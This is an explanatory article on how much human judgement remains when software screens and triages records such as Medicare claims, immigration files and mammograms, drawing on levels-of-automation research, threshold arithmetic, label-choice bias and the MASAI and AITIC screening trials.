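# How much human judgement remains in AI-assisted screening and triage of records

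## What happens to a record between the software's first look and the human signature?

AI-assisted screening and triage is the use of software to sort records before people examine them. A record may be an insurance claim, a mammogram, a benefit file, a bank transaction or a doctor's referral. Screening separates the records that need attention from those that do not. Triage determines which records people read first, who reads them, how closely, and which ones nobody reads. The software ranges from lists of fixed rules to models that have learned patterns from past cases. In many of these systems, a human reviewer then examines the record and signs the decision. How much human judgement that signature reflects depends on what happened earlier, starting with whether the record reached a reviewer.

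Organisations adopt these tools mostly because they have more records than their staff can read. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays more than a billion claims a year, according to *Medicare* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* also points to a global shortage of qualified staff. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* adds a concern about consistency between diagnoses.

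Fraud examiners give similar reasons. In the ACFE and SAS's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 91% of respondents rated data analytics at least fairly beneficial for the volume of cases they could handle, and 88% said the same of automating time-consuming work. The ACFE is a professional association of fraud examiners, and SAS sells analytics software. They sent the survey to 77,392 members and got 713 usable responses, so these are the opinions of a small and possibly keen minority. Even in this group, only 25% of organisations use AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18% in 2024.

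### From intake to appeal

A Medicare claim illustrates the whole route. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes it in detail. At intake, a hospital or doctor sends an electronic form to a contractor, a private firm that processes claims for one region. The form carries codes for the patient, provider, date, service and diagnosis. The medical notes stay with the provider unless someone asks for them.

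The contractor's software then applies "edits", or fixed checks. Early edits look for missing fields and duplicates. The system rejects exact copies and sends suspected copies to further checks or to a person. More than 4.5 million later edits catch codes that should not be billed together and quantities that make no medical sense, such as a bill for trimming 13 toenails. Others compare the diagnosis with Medicare's coverage rules. If the claim passes, the contractor must pay within 30 days or owe interest.

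Other systems score each record by how suspicious it looks instead of passing or failing it, and the organisation chooses a threshold. The software flags every record above the threshold. Records below it are cleared, and may get less human reading or none. Medicare's Fraud Prevention System scores providers rather than single claims, and investigators use the scores to decide which provider to look into first. Officials at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told GAO that they have no authority to deny an individual claim on data analytics alone. An edit, however, can deny a claim with no person involved.

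Flagged records wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them. In Medicare's manual reviews, clinicians and coders compare the claim with the medical notes. GAO says generally under 1% of claims are reviewed this way, but MedPAC says 8% to 14% were initially denied in 2024, depending on the type of claim. So most denials must have gone out without anyone reading the patient's notes.

A provider or patient can appeal a denial through five levels, but nobody appeals a payment that should not have gone out. To find those payments, Medicare relies on reviews after payment and on an annual random sample of about 37,500 claims. Reviewers check the sampled claims whether or not any software flagged them, so a person sees some claims that the software let through. Based on the sample, the rate of improper payments was 6.6% in fiscal year 2025. Missing or insufficient paperwork accounts for 68% of that,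 so the rate is not an estimate of fraud.

Mistakes at intake can survive all of these steps, and even a careful reviewer can reach the wrong answer from a wrong record. In October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, moved its border checks to a system called Helios, in which staff could no longer correct records themselves. According to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a notice from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, officers wrongly detained people for extra checks because of inaccurate records. In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the corrections. A temporary reporting route followed a year later, and by March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents.

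### Four arrangements

Systems that share these steps can leave the reviewer with very different jobs. (Researchers also sort systems by the stage of automation, meaning which step the software performs: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or carrying it out.)

**The software only orders the queue.** Innolitics' *Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software* reproduces the US rules for one class of radiology software, which alerts clinicians to time-sensitive scans. The software does not remove any case from the reading queue or point to a spot in the image. The definition from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, adds that the software gives no information from its analysis beyond the alert. A radiologist still reads every scan. The harm from an error is delay, because an urgent scan without an alert waits its ordinary turn.

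**The software flags records and people read the flagged ones.** Under the Home Office's privacy assessment for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement, officers must verify every alert before they approach anyone, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert. This protects their privacy, but it also means that nobody can check later for faces the software missed.

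**Software can clear a record without anyone reading it.** Article 21 of the law governing ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, has the central system issue an authorisation automatically when its checks produce no hit. If there is a hit, people verify it, and if they confirm it, a national office issues or refuses the authorisation. The system can therefore approve an application without an official, but it cannot refuse one. According to *ETIAS Central Unit*, a page by the EU's border agency, Frontex, a planned annual report will include the number of automatic and manual authorisations.

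Software that flags some records often clears the rest, because people read only the flagged ones. It matters whether someone handles the unflagged records later, as a claims clerk might, or whether the software's score is the last step.

**The software recommends a decision that a person signs.** The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies business rules to migrants' records and suggests the next immigration action to consider. According to the Home Office's account, reproduced by the ICO, a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, and there are no targets for either. IPIC also sorts its results into a queue by priority.

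Mixtures like this are common. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with over 100,000 women, in which software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, but about 90% got one reader instead of the standard two, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

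### What 100,000 claims look like after sorting

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all records that have the problem. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the fraudulent claims. It also flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
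| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 honest claims that were flagged are false positives, and the 200 frauds that weren't are false negatives. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged records that have the problem. Here it is 800 out of 5,750, or 13.9%, so about six in seven flagged claims are honest.

That can look odd for a tool that finds 80% of fraud. The reason is the base rate: honest claims outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 80% of a small one. In general,

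positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

which here gives 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.139. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of 64%. At 0.1% it would be 1.6%. A reviewer who knows only how accurate the tool is cannot tell how far to trust a flag.

The odds are similar in breast screening. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, 14.9% of recalls for further tests led to a cancer diagnosis without AI, compared with 17.9% with it; in MASAI the figures were 24.8% and 28.3%, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports. These percentages include the effect of the radiologists' judgement, so they do not measure the software's flags alone.

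If the insurer announces that a human makes the final decision, that is true only of the 5,750 flagged claims, which reviewers read and sign individually. The insurer pays the 94,250 cleared claims based on the software's score alone. Even flawless reviewers would only release the 4,950 honest claims and confirm the 800 frauds that were flagged. They would never see the other 200 frauds, so the software's 80% sensitivity is the largest share of fraud the insurer can find this way.

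This may still be a sensible trade-off. About one in 470 cleared claims (0.21%) is fraudulent, compared with one in 100 before sorting, and reviewers have only about a seventeenth of the claims to read. But a real insurer would not know the 0.21% figure without reading some cleared claims, and a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about two frauds.

Past mammograms offer an unusual chance to check the records that software would clear, because radiologists have already read them all. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a system on Norwegian records from 2004 to 2021. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.8%. They also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screening rounds, or 34.5%. Two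 radiologists had read those examinations at the time without diagnosing cancer, so it would be unfair to blame the software for all 625. The 107 would more clearly be losses from relying on the software, because radiologists did find them. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, say it is unclear where to set such a threshold and propose their own method, which they tried on 114,229 mammograms.

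### What the signature can mean

Even when a record reaches a reviewer, the approval may be a nominal sign-off, meaning that it could not change the outcome or in practice does not. A reviewer has real control when they have the information, time, competence and authority to decide differently from the software, and do so when it is wrong. An override is a final human decision that differs from the software's recommendation.

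The override rate reveals little about whether reviewers are in real control until someone has worked out how often the software is wrong. Suppose each flag in the insurer's system comes with a recommendation to deny. Reviewers in real control would override about 86 of every 100, since that many flagged claims are honest. If they overrode only five, they would be signing refusals for thousands of honest claimants. But if a tool's recommendations were right 99 times in 100, good reviewers would override only one in 100.

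The argument over IPIC is about this gap. The Home Office says staff may reject any recommendation. In *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents obtained through freedom of information requests, the campaign group Privacy International objects that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group has since complained to the ICO that such "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, Computer Weekly reports.

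The objection is serious, because disagreeing takes extra time for an official with a backlog, and people tend to favour automated cues over other evidence, which researchers call automation bias. But it is still an inference from the design of a form. Showing that sign-off is nominal would require knowing how many of IPIC's wrong recommendations officials accepted, and the Home Office would need the same number to show that officials have real control.

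## Which parts of the judgement does the software take over?

Engineers were working on this question long before anyone used software to sort claims. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At the time people tended to call a system either automated or manual. The two engineers proposed ten levels between those extremes. The wording varies in later versions, but the scale usually runs like this:

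| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
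| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no human involvement |

IPIC, the Home Office tool that suggests immigration actions for staff to accept or reject, would be at level 4 or 5. A Medicare edit that denies a claim without human involvement is at level 7 or above. For a reviewer with a backlog, the biggest step is probably from level 5 to level 6, because a file that would stay undecided at level 5 until someone opened it is decided by the software at level 6 once the time for review runs out.

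Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the 1978 report was never intended to give any. In 2000, Sheridan himself said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

The scale has another weakness when applied to reading files, because it is mostly about who picks an action and who carries it out. Two claims reviewers could both be working at level 4 even though one sees the patient's full medical notes and the other sees only four lines that the software extracted, which leaves the second reviewer much less to judge with.

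### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that software can take over into four stages. Information acquisition is collecting and filtering the raw material, information analysis is combining it into an assessment, decision selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is doing it. In a hospital, software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and run the pump that delivers the drug.

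Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, software can make the diagnosis while the doctor chooses the treatment unaided, or the reverse. The three researchers wanted designers to choose the level for each stage by considering first its effect on the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, and then the software's reliability and the consequences of a mistake.

The stages were designed with cockpits and control rooms in mind, but they don't depend on machinery. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies them to information-processing jobs in general. The table below applies them to three screening workflows. The mammogram column follows the MASAI trial, in which a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. The other two columns describe plausible designs, and real banks and insurers will differ. Insurance pre-approval means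 the insurer must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it.

| Stage | Mammogram triage | Bank fraud alerts | Insurance pre-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Low: the radiologist sees the complete images | High: software collects the payment, device and account history | High: software extracts codes and passages from the medical notes |
| Information analysis | High: software gives a risk score, but the radiologist also reads the images | High: software scores the payment and flags it above a threshold | High: software compares the extract with the insurer's criteria |
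| Decision selection | None: radiologists decide whether to recall the woman | Low: an analyst decides whether the payment is fraudulent | Medium: software recommends an answer and a clinician decides |
| Action implementation | None: staff arrange the recall | High: software holds the payment before the analyst sees it | None: nothing takes effect until the clinician issues the decision |

The last column shows why knowing that a human takes the final step is not enough. Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to approve a back operation, and the insurer's criteria require the patient to have tried physiotherapy first. The patient did, but the only evidence is a scanned letter on page 140 of the notes, and the software misses it. The clinician sees an extract that doesn't mention physiotherapy, a criterion marked as unmet and a recommendation to refuse. She can disagree, and nothing happens until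 she signs, but the mistake happened in the first two stages, which were almost entirely automated. Even if she read the extract carefully, she would reach the same wrong answer. To catch the mistake, she would need a reason to open the full notes.

In the bank column, the software holds the payment before a person decides whether there is any fraud. The hold has already affected the customer by the time the analyst judges the case, so she is deciding whether to undo it.

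In mammogram triage, the software's role depends on the decision. When a radiologist decides whether a woman needs further tests, the software only contributes an analysis, and the radiologist can look at the same images. When the decision is how many radiologists should read her mammogram, the software gathers the information, analyses it and selects the answer, and the mammogram goes to one reader or two accordingly. A programme can therefore truthfully say that doctors make every diagnosis, even though software decides how much of their attention each woman gets.

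### The work that remains

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that when machines take over most of a job, the part left to people is often not the easy part. She wrote about industrial plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Automating the easy parts can also make the difficult parts harder, because operators kept track of the process by doing the easy parts. She described operators of manually controlled plants who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

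The operator's other remaining task is monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

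Her deeper objection was that monitoring the computer is "an impossible task", because it's unclear what the operator should compare its decisions with. If the computer can consider more factors than a person, and do it faster, nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear which answer to accept when the operator and the computer disagree.

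This applies quite directly to a reviewer of fraud scores. An analyst who sees a score of 0.91 can't recompute it from hundreds of variables. She can look at the payment and decide whether it seems suspicious, which is useful, but that is a separate judgement based on less data. Checking also takes time. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

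She still wanted reliable automatic responses to failures that happen within seconds. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in and would lose the skill to do so.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her argument to human factors researchers themselves. Their field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, although few of its solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Employers who buy screening software to make reviewers' decisions more consistent have a similar problem, because they also need reviewers to disagree with the software when it is wrong.

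### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's paper supported its argument with examples. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tried to test part of that argument with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They defined a higher degree of automation as working at a higher level within a stage, extending to a later stage, or both.

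This definition ranks systems but does not measure how much they differ. It also cannot rank every pair. For example, one tool might condense a whole claim file into a page and recommend nothing, while another leaves the file unchanged but recommends denial. The first does more at an early stage and the second does more at a later one, so neither has the higher degree of automation. None of the 18 experiments made a comparison like this, although an insurer choosing software might well have to.

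The researchers expected a trade-off, which they called the lumberjack effect: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. People with more automation should do better while it works and worse when it fails. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which says how far two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical). These were the averages:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Kendall's tau |
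|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of what one is supervising. The workload result just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The other three results met it, though the one for situation awareness did so only barely.

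The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation of information or analysis with automation that also helped choose the action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers argued that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so those who no longer choose are less ready to take over. They recommended that people stay at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

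The tau of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The team also looked for this boundary after seeing the main results. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the team ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. A tau near −1 therefore means that more automation consistently went with worse performance, but it does not measure the size of the difference.

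Not every individual experiment fit the pattern either. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the 18, people benefited most when the computer carried out actions for them, and they recovered worse when it then failed. Those results fit, but people also had higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option. They performed worst when person and computer drew up the options together, so sharing a stage isn't automatically a safe compromise.

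Another problem with applying these results to records is that in the nine experiments behind the −0.34, the automation stopped and people had to do its task by hand. When a claims reviewer's software fails, it usually keeps running and recommends the wrong thing, without any sign of failure. The meta-analysis did include cases where people followed incorrect advice, but counted them as a loss of situation awareness, for which the evidence was more mixed. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss of awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

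### The dispute over experts and real work

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to whether levels of automation were still a useful idea. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* recounts that David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened the issue by setting out the criticisms, including that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Kaber wanted to refine the models rather than drop them. Sheridan, forty years after his own scale, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected it to keep relying largely on experience and trial and error.

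In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning were ready to give up the idea. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone but students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, made it worse once and had no effect twice. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. They thought the trade-off might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence for it in complex jobs.

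They also reported that practitioners had tried the levels and dropped them. Several airlines had written policies around a fixed hierarchy, then found that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that have no single order. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the stages-and-levels approach. He argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

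*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) added new data to the disagreement. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The predicted effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

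Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The automation under study was software that guided crews through procedures, and it never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant.
- The awareness measure asked crews how important various readings were, when it should have asked what the readings currently showed.
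- The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased, and the study gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in a reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. Wickens and his co-authors accepted that the question remained open for real workplaces. The argument has since shifted to what should count as an automation failure.

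The objection about the valve seems the strongest. In a claims department, the valve corresponds to a fraudulent claim and the procedure software to the tool that screens it. The nuclear simulator study suggests that experts with a working tool can handle a bad record well, perhaps better than with less automation. The laboratory experiments suggest that people, mostly students, struggle when a tool they relied on disappears. Neither situation matches that of an experienced reviewer whose tool is running normally but recommends the wrong answer, so neither the −0.90 nor the simulator study proves whether she will sign the wrong decision.

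### From control rooms to files

The four stages are still useful for records even if the trade-off turns out to be weaker than Onnasch and colleagues thought, because we can use them to ask where a reviewer's own assessment comes from. A radiologist who reads the full images has evidence that doesn't depend on the software's analysis, while the clinician with the extract has none, however much authority she has to refuse the recommendation. An employer could promise that a human makes the decision in either case, though the two jobs are very different.

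Some of Bainbridge's worries matter less for files. A chemical process keeps changing while the operator tries to understand it, and the employer can't slow it down. A claim stays the same while the reviewer takes another ten minutes, requests the original notes or asks a colleague. If she doesn't have ten minutes, the reason is usually staffing, targets or a legal deadline, and her employer can do something about the first two.

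Errors are harder to detect in files than in a plant. When something goes wrong in a plant, temperatures and pressures eventually change, and an operator has some chance of noticing. A wrongly denied claim looks just like a rightly denied one unless someone appeals, and an insurer may never discover that a claim it paid was fraudulent. Reviewers can therefore repeat the same mistake for years without the feedback that, as Bainbridge noted, people need to develop their knowledge of a process.

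When software sorts records, assigning a single level of automation to the whole system also hides differences between the records. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the cleared claims were at level 7 or above, while the flagged claims were at level 4 or 5 if they came with a recommendation. Someone who studied only the reviewers would conclude that the whole system was moderately automated.

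The levels and the stages also leave out the person who set the threshold, who may never review a claim. By moving the threshold, that person can shift thousands of claims from level 4 to level 7 without changing anything on the reviewer's screen.

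## Who decides which records a person reads?

The software only ranks the claims by how suspicious they look. Whoever sets the threshold, say a manager at the insurer in the earlier example, decides how far down the ranking people read, and that single judgement applies to every claim. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how many reviewers the insurer employs.

### A needless check or a missed fraud

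There is a standard way to turn the costs of mistakes into a threshold. Call the probability that a claim is fraudulent p, the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN. If the insurer flags the claim, there is a 1 − p chance that it was honest, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the insurer clears it, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

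p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If checking an honest claim costs $20 in staff time, and missing a fraud costs $1,980 more than catching it, the threshold for flagging a claim is a fraud probability of 20 ÷ (20 + 1,980), or 1%. About 99 in 100 flagged claims just above that threshold are honest, but reading them still saves money on average.

But the $20 covers only the insurer's own costs. An honest claimant whose claim is flagged also waits for her money and may have to send more documents. If the insurer values that burden at another $200, a false positive costs $220 and the threshold rises to 220 ÷ 2,200, or 10%. The threshold rises only because the manager now counts the burden on the claimant, since the software and the claims are the same. The harms are even harder to compare in breast screening, because a false positive means worry and further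 tests for a healthy woman, while a false negative can mean a later cancer diagnosis.

The formula also needs real probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the claims the software scores at 5% should turn out to be fraudulent. Many tools don't produce probabilities. Transpara, a mammography program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores examinations from 1 to 10, and its designers set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score. A 10 means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth or so. To turn that score into a probability, someone has to work out from past cases how often such examinations contain a cancer.

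A screening programme that updates its AI software but keeps the same threshold may change which women get a closer look. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model that also uses a top score of 10. The older version gave that score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. The share for interval cancers barely changed (45.0% and 44.5%).

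### When staffing sets the threshold

An organisation may not have enough staff to read every record above the threshold that the formula recommends. If the insurer's reviewers can read only 3,000 claims, the manager has to raise the threshold until only 3,000 are left. Suppose that happens at a 5% probability of fraud. Under the formula, 5% is the right threshold if a missed fraud costs 19 times as much as a needless check, but the insurer's own figures put the ratio at 99. The limited staffing budget therefore leads the manager to set the threshold as if the lower ratio were correct, even if nobody at the insurer believes it is.

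A threshold based on capacity also moves with the workload. If claims double in January and the number of reviewers doesn't, the software will clear some claims that a person would have read in December. Reading the highest scores first is still a sensible way to use limited time, but the resulting threshold mostly reflects how many people the insurer hired, even though it can look like a technical finding about which claims are safe.

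MRI can find cancers that mammograms miss, but the equipment is expensive and qualified staff are scarce. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, therefore used AI to look for the women most likely to benefit. It invited women whose mammograms were negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and then chose at random who would get an MRI. Women just below the cutoff were not invited, although their scores were much the same as those of women just above it.

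### A good prediction of the wrong thing

Moving the threshold doesn't help much if the score predicts the wrong thing. The best-known case comes from US programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that places are limited, so health systems use risk scores to find the patients who would benefit most.

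In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues examined one such algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. Chicago Booth, part of Mullainathan's university, summarises the study in *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The algorithm automatically identified patients for the programme if they were at or above the 97th percentile of risk. It flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrolment, which depended on their doctor's opinion.

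The algorithm's designers had used future health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but Black patients received less treatment than equally ill white patients, so they cost less and got lower scores. This happened even though the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. They made up 17.7% of the patients whom the algorithm identified automatically, and the researchers calculated that without the bias the figure would have been 46.5%.

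Obermeyer and colleagues looked at which patients actually enrolled and found that doctors had corrected only a small part of the bias. Doctors had limited room to do more because the same score determined which patients they considered, so they might never consider someone who was very ill but had cost little. The score also would not have looked faulty to a doctor who compared it with the patient's bills, because it predicted costs accurately.

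Changing what the score predicted worked much better. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new version reduced the bias by 86% by one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the 46.5% shouldn't be applied to other hospitals. The manufacturer's check suggests that the problem wasn't limited to that centre.

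Brookings, a think tank in Washington, calls this kind of error "label choice bias" and argues that regulators can detect it by comparing an algorithm's scores with the outcome they should predict, without seeing how the algorithm works. A claims department that tried this might find the same problem, because software trained on past denials predicts which claims earlier reviewers would have denied, including those they denied by mistake.

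### MASAI: one reader or two

Two recent breast-screening trials, both aimed at saving radiologists' time, tested different thresholds on the same version of Transpara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the paper on Germany's PRAIM study, describes radiologists' screening work as reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

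The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier studies of past mammograms in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. The radiologists could see each score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images unaided before looking at the software's marks on suspicious areas.

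The interim results, from the first 80,000 women, show how unevenly the cancers were spread:

| Score | Radiologists per examination | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score another 306 examinations. Altogether, the AI group needed 46,345 readings and the control group 83,231, which gives the 44.3% reduction in workload. The team didn't time the radiologists, but estimated that the difference would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading at 50 examinations an hour.

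The larger question, whether single readers would miss more cancers, took two years of follow-up to answer. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 women.

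MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the AI-supported method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method passed narrowly. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. The university announced 12% fewer interval cancers, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

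The 20% margin was also a human judgement, made once for everybody. Lång and colleagues say they chose it by considering both interval cancers and reading workload. In effect, they decided how many more interval cancers they would accept in return for fewer readings. Researchers who cared less about workload might have chosen a 10% margin, which the same results would not have met.

Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. This raises the possibility of overdiagnosis, finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. In the interim results, the AI group had more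 in situ cancers (60, compared with 38), which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. But Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, so overdiagnosis of in situ cancers probably isn't the main explanation.

Radiologists in MASAI's AI group had scores and marks that the control group lacked. These may have helped them find cancers that a second reader would otherwise have caught, so the trial doesn't show that the second reader adds nothing. The team wanted the scores to influence radiologists, and expected them to recall fewer healthy women after a low score and miss fewer cancers after a high one. They also warned that if trials like theirs showed the software to be safe, radiologists might come to rely on it too much. MASAI couldn't test this because, as AJMC (2026) notes, it covered only one screening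 round. Its radiologists also worked at a single centre, and most were experienced.

### AITIC: scans that nobody reads

In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers says the MASAI method still needs at least one radiologist per scan. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested what happens without one (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening*).

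Each of the 31,301 women in AITIC had her scan assessed in two ways. Two radiologists read it without AI, as usual. In parallel, Transpara scored it, and a score of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading. Two other readings, with AI support, followed if the score was 8 to 10. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* gives the totals:

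| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The workload fell by 63.6% and radiologists found 15.2% more cancers, but recalls rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had allowed for a relative increase of up to 5%. Since the whole interval is above that limit, more data would be unlikely to bring the increase within it.

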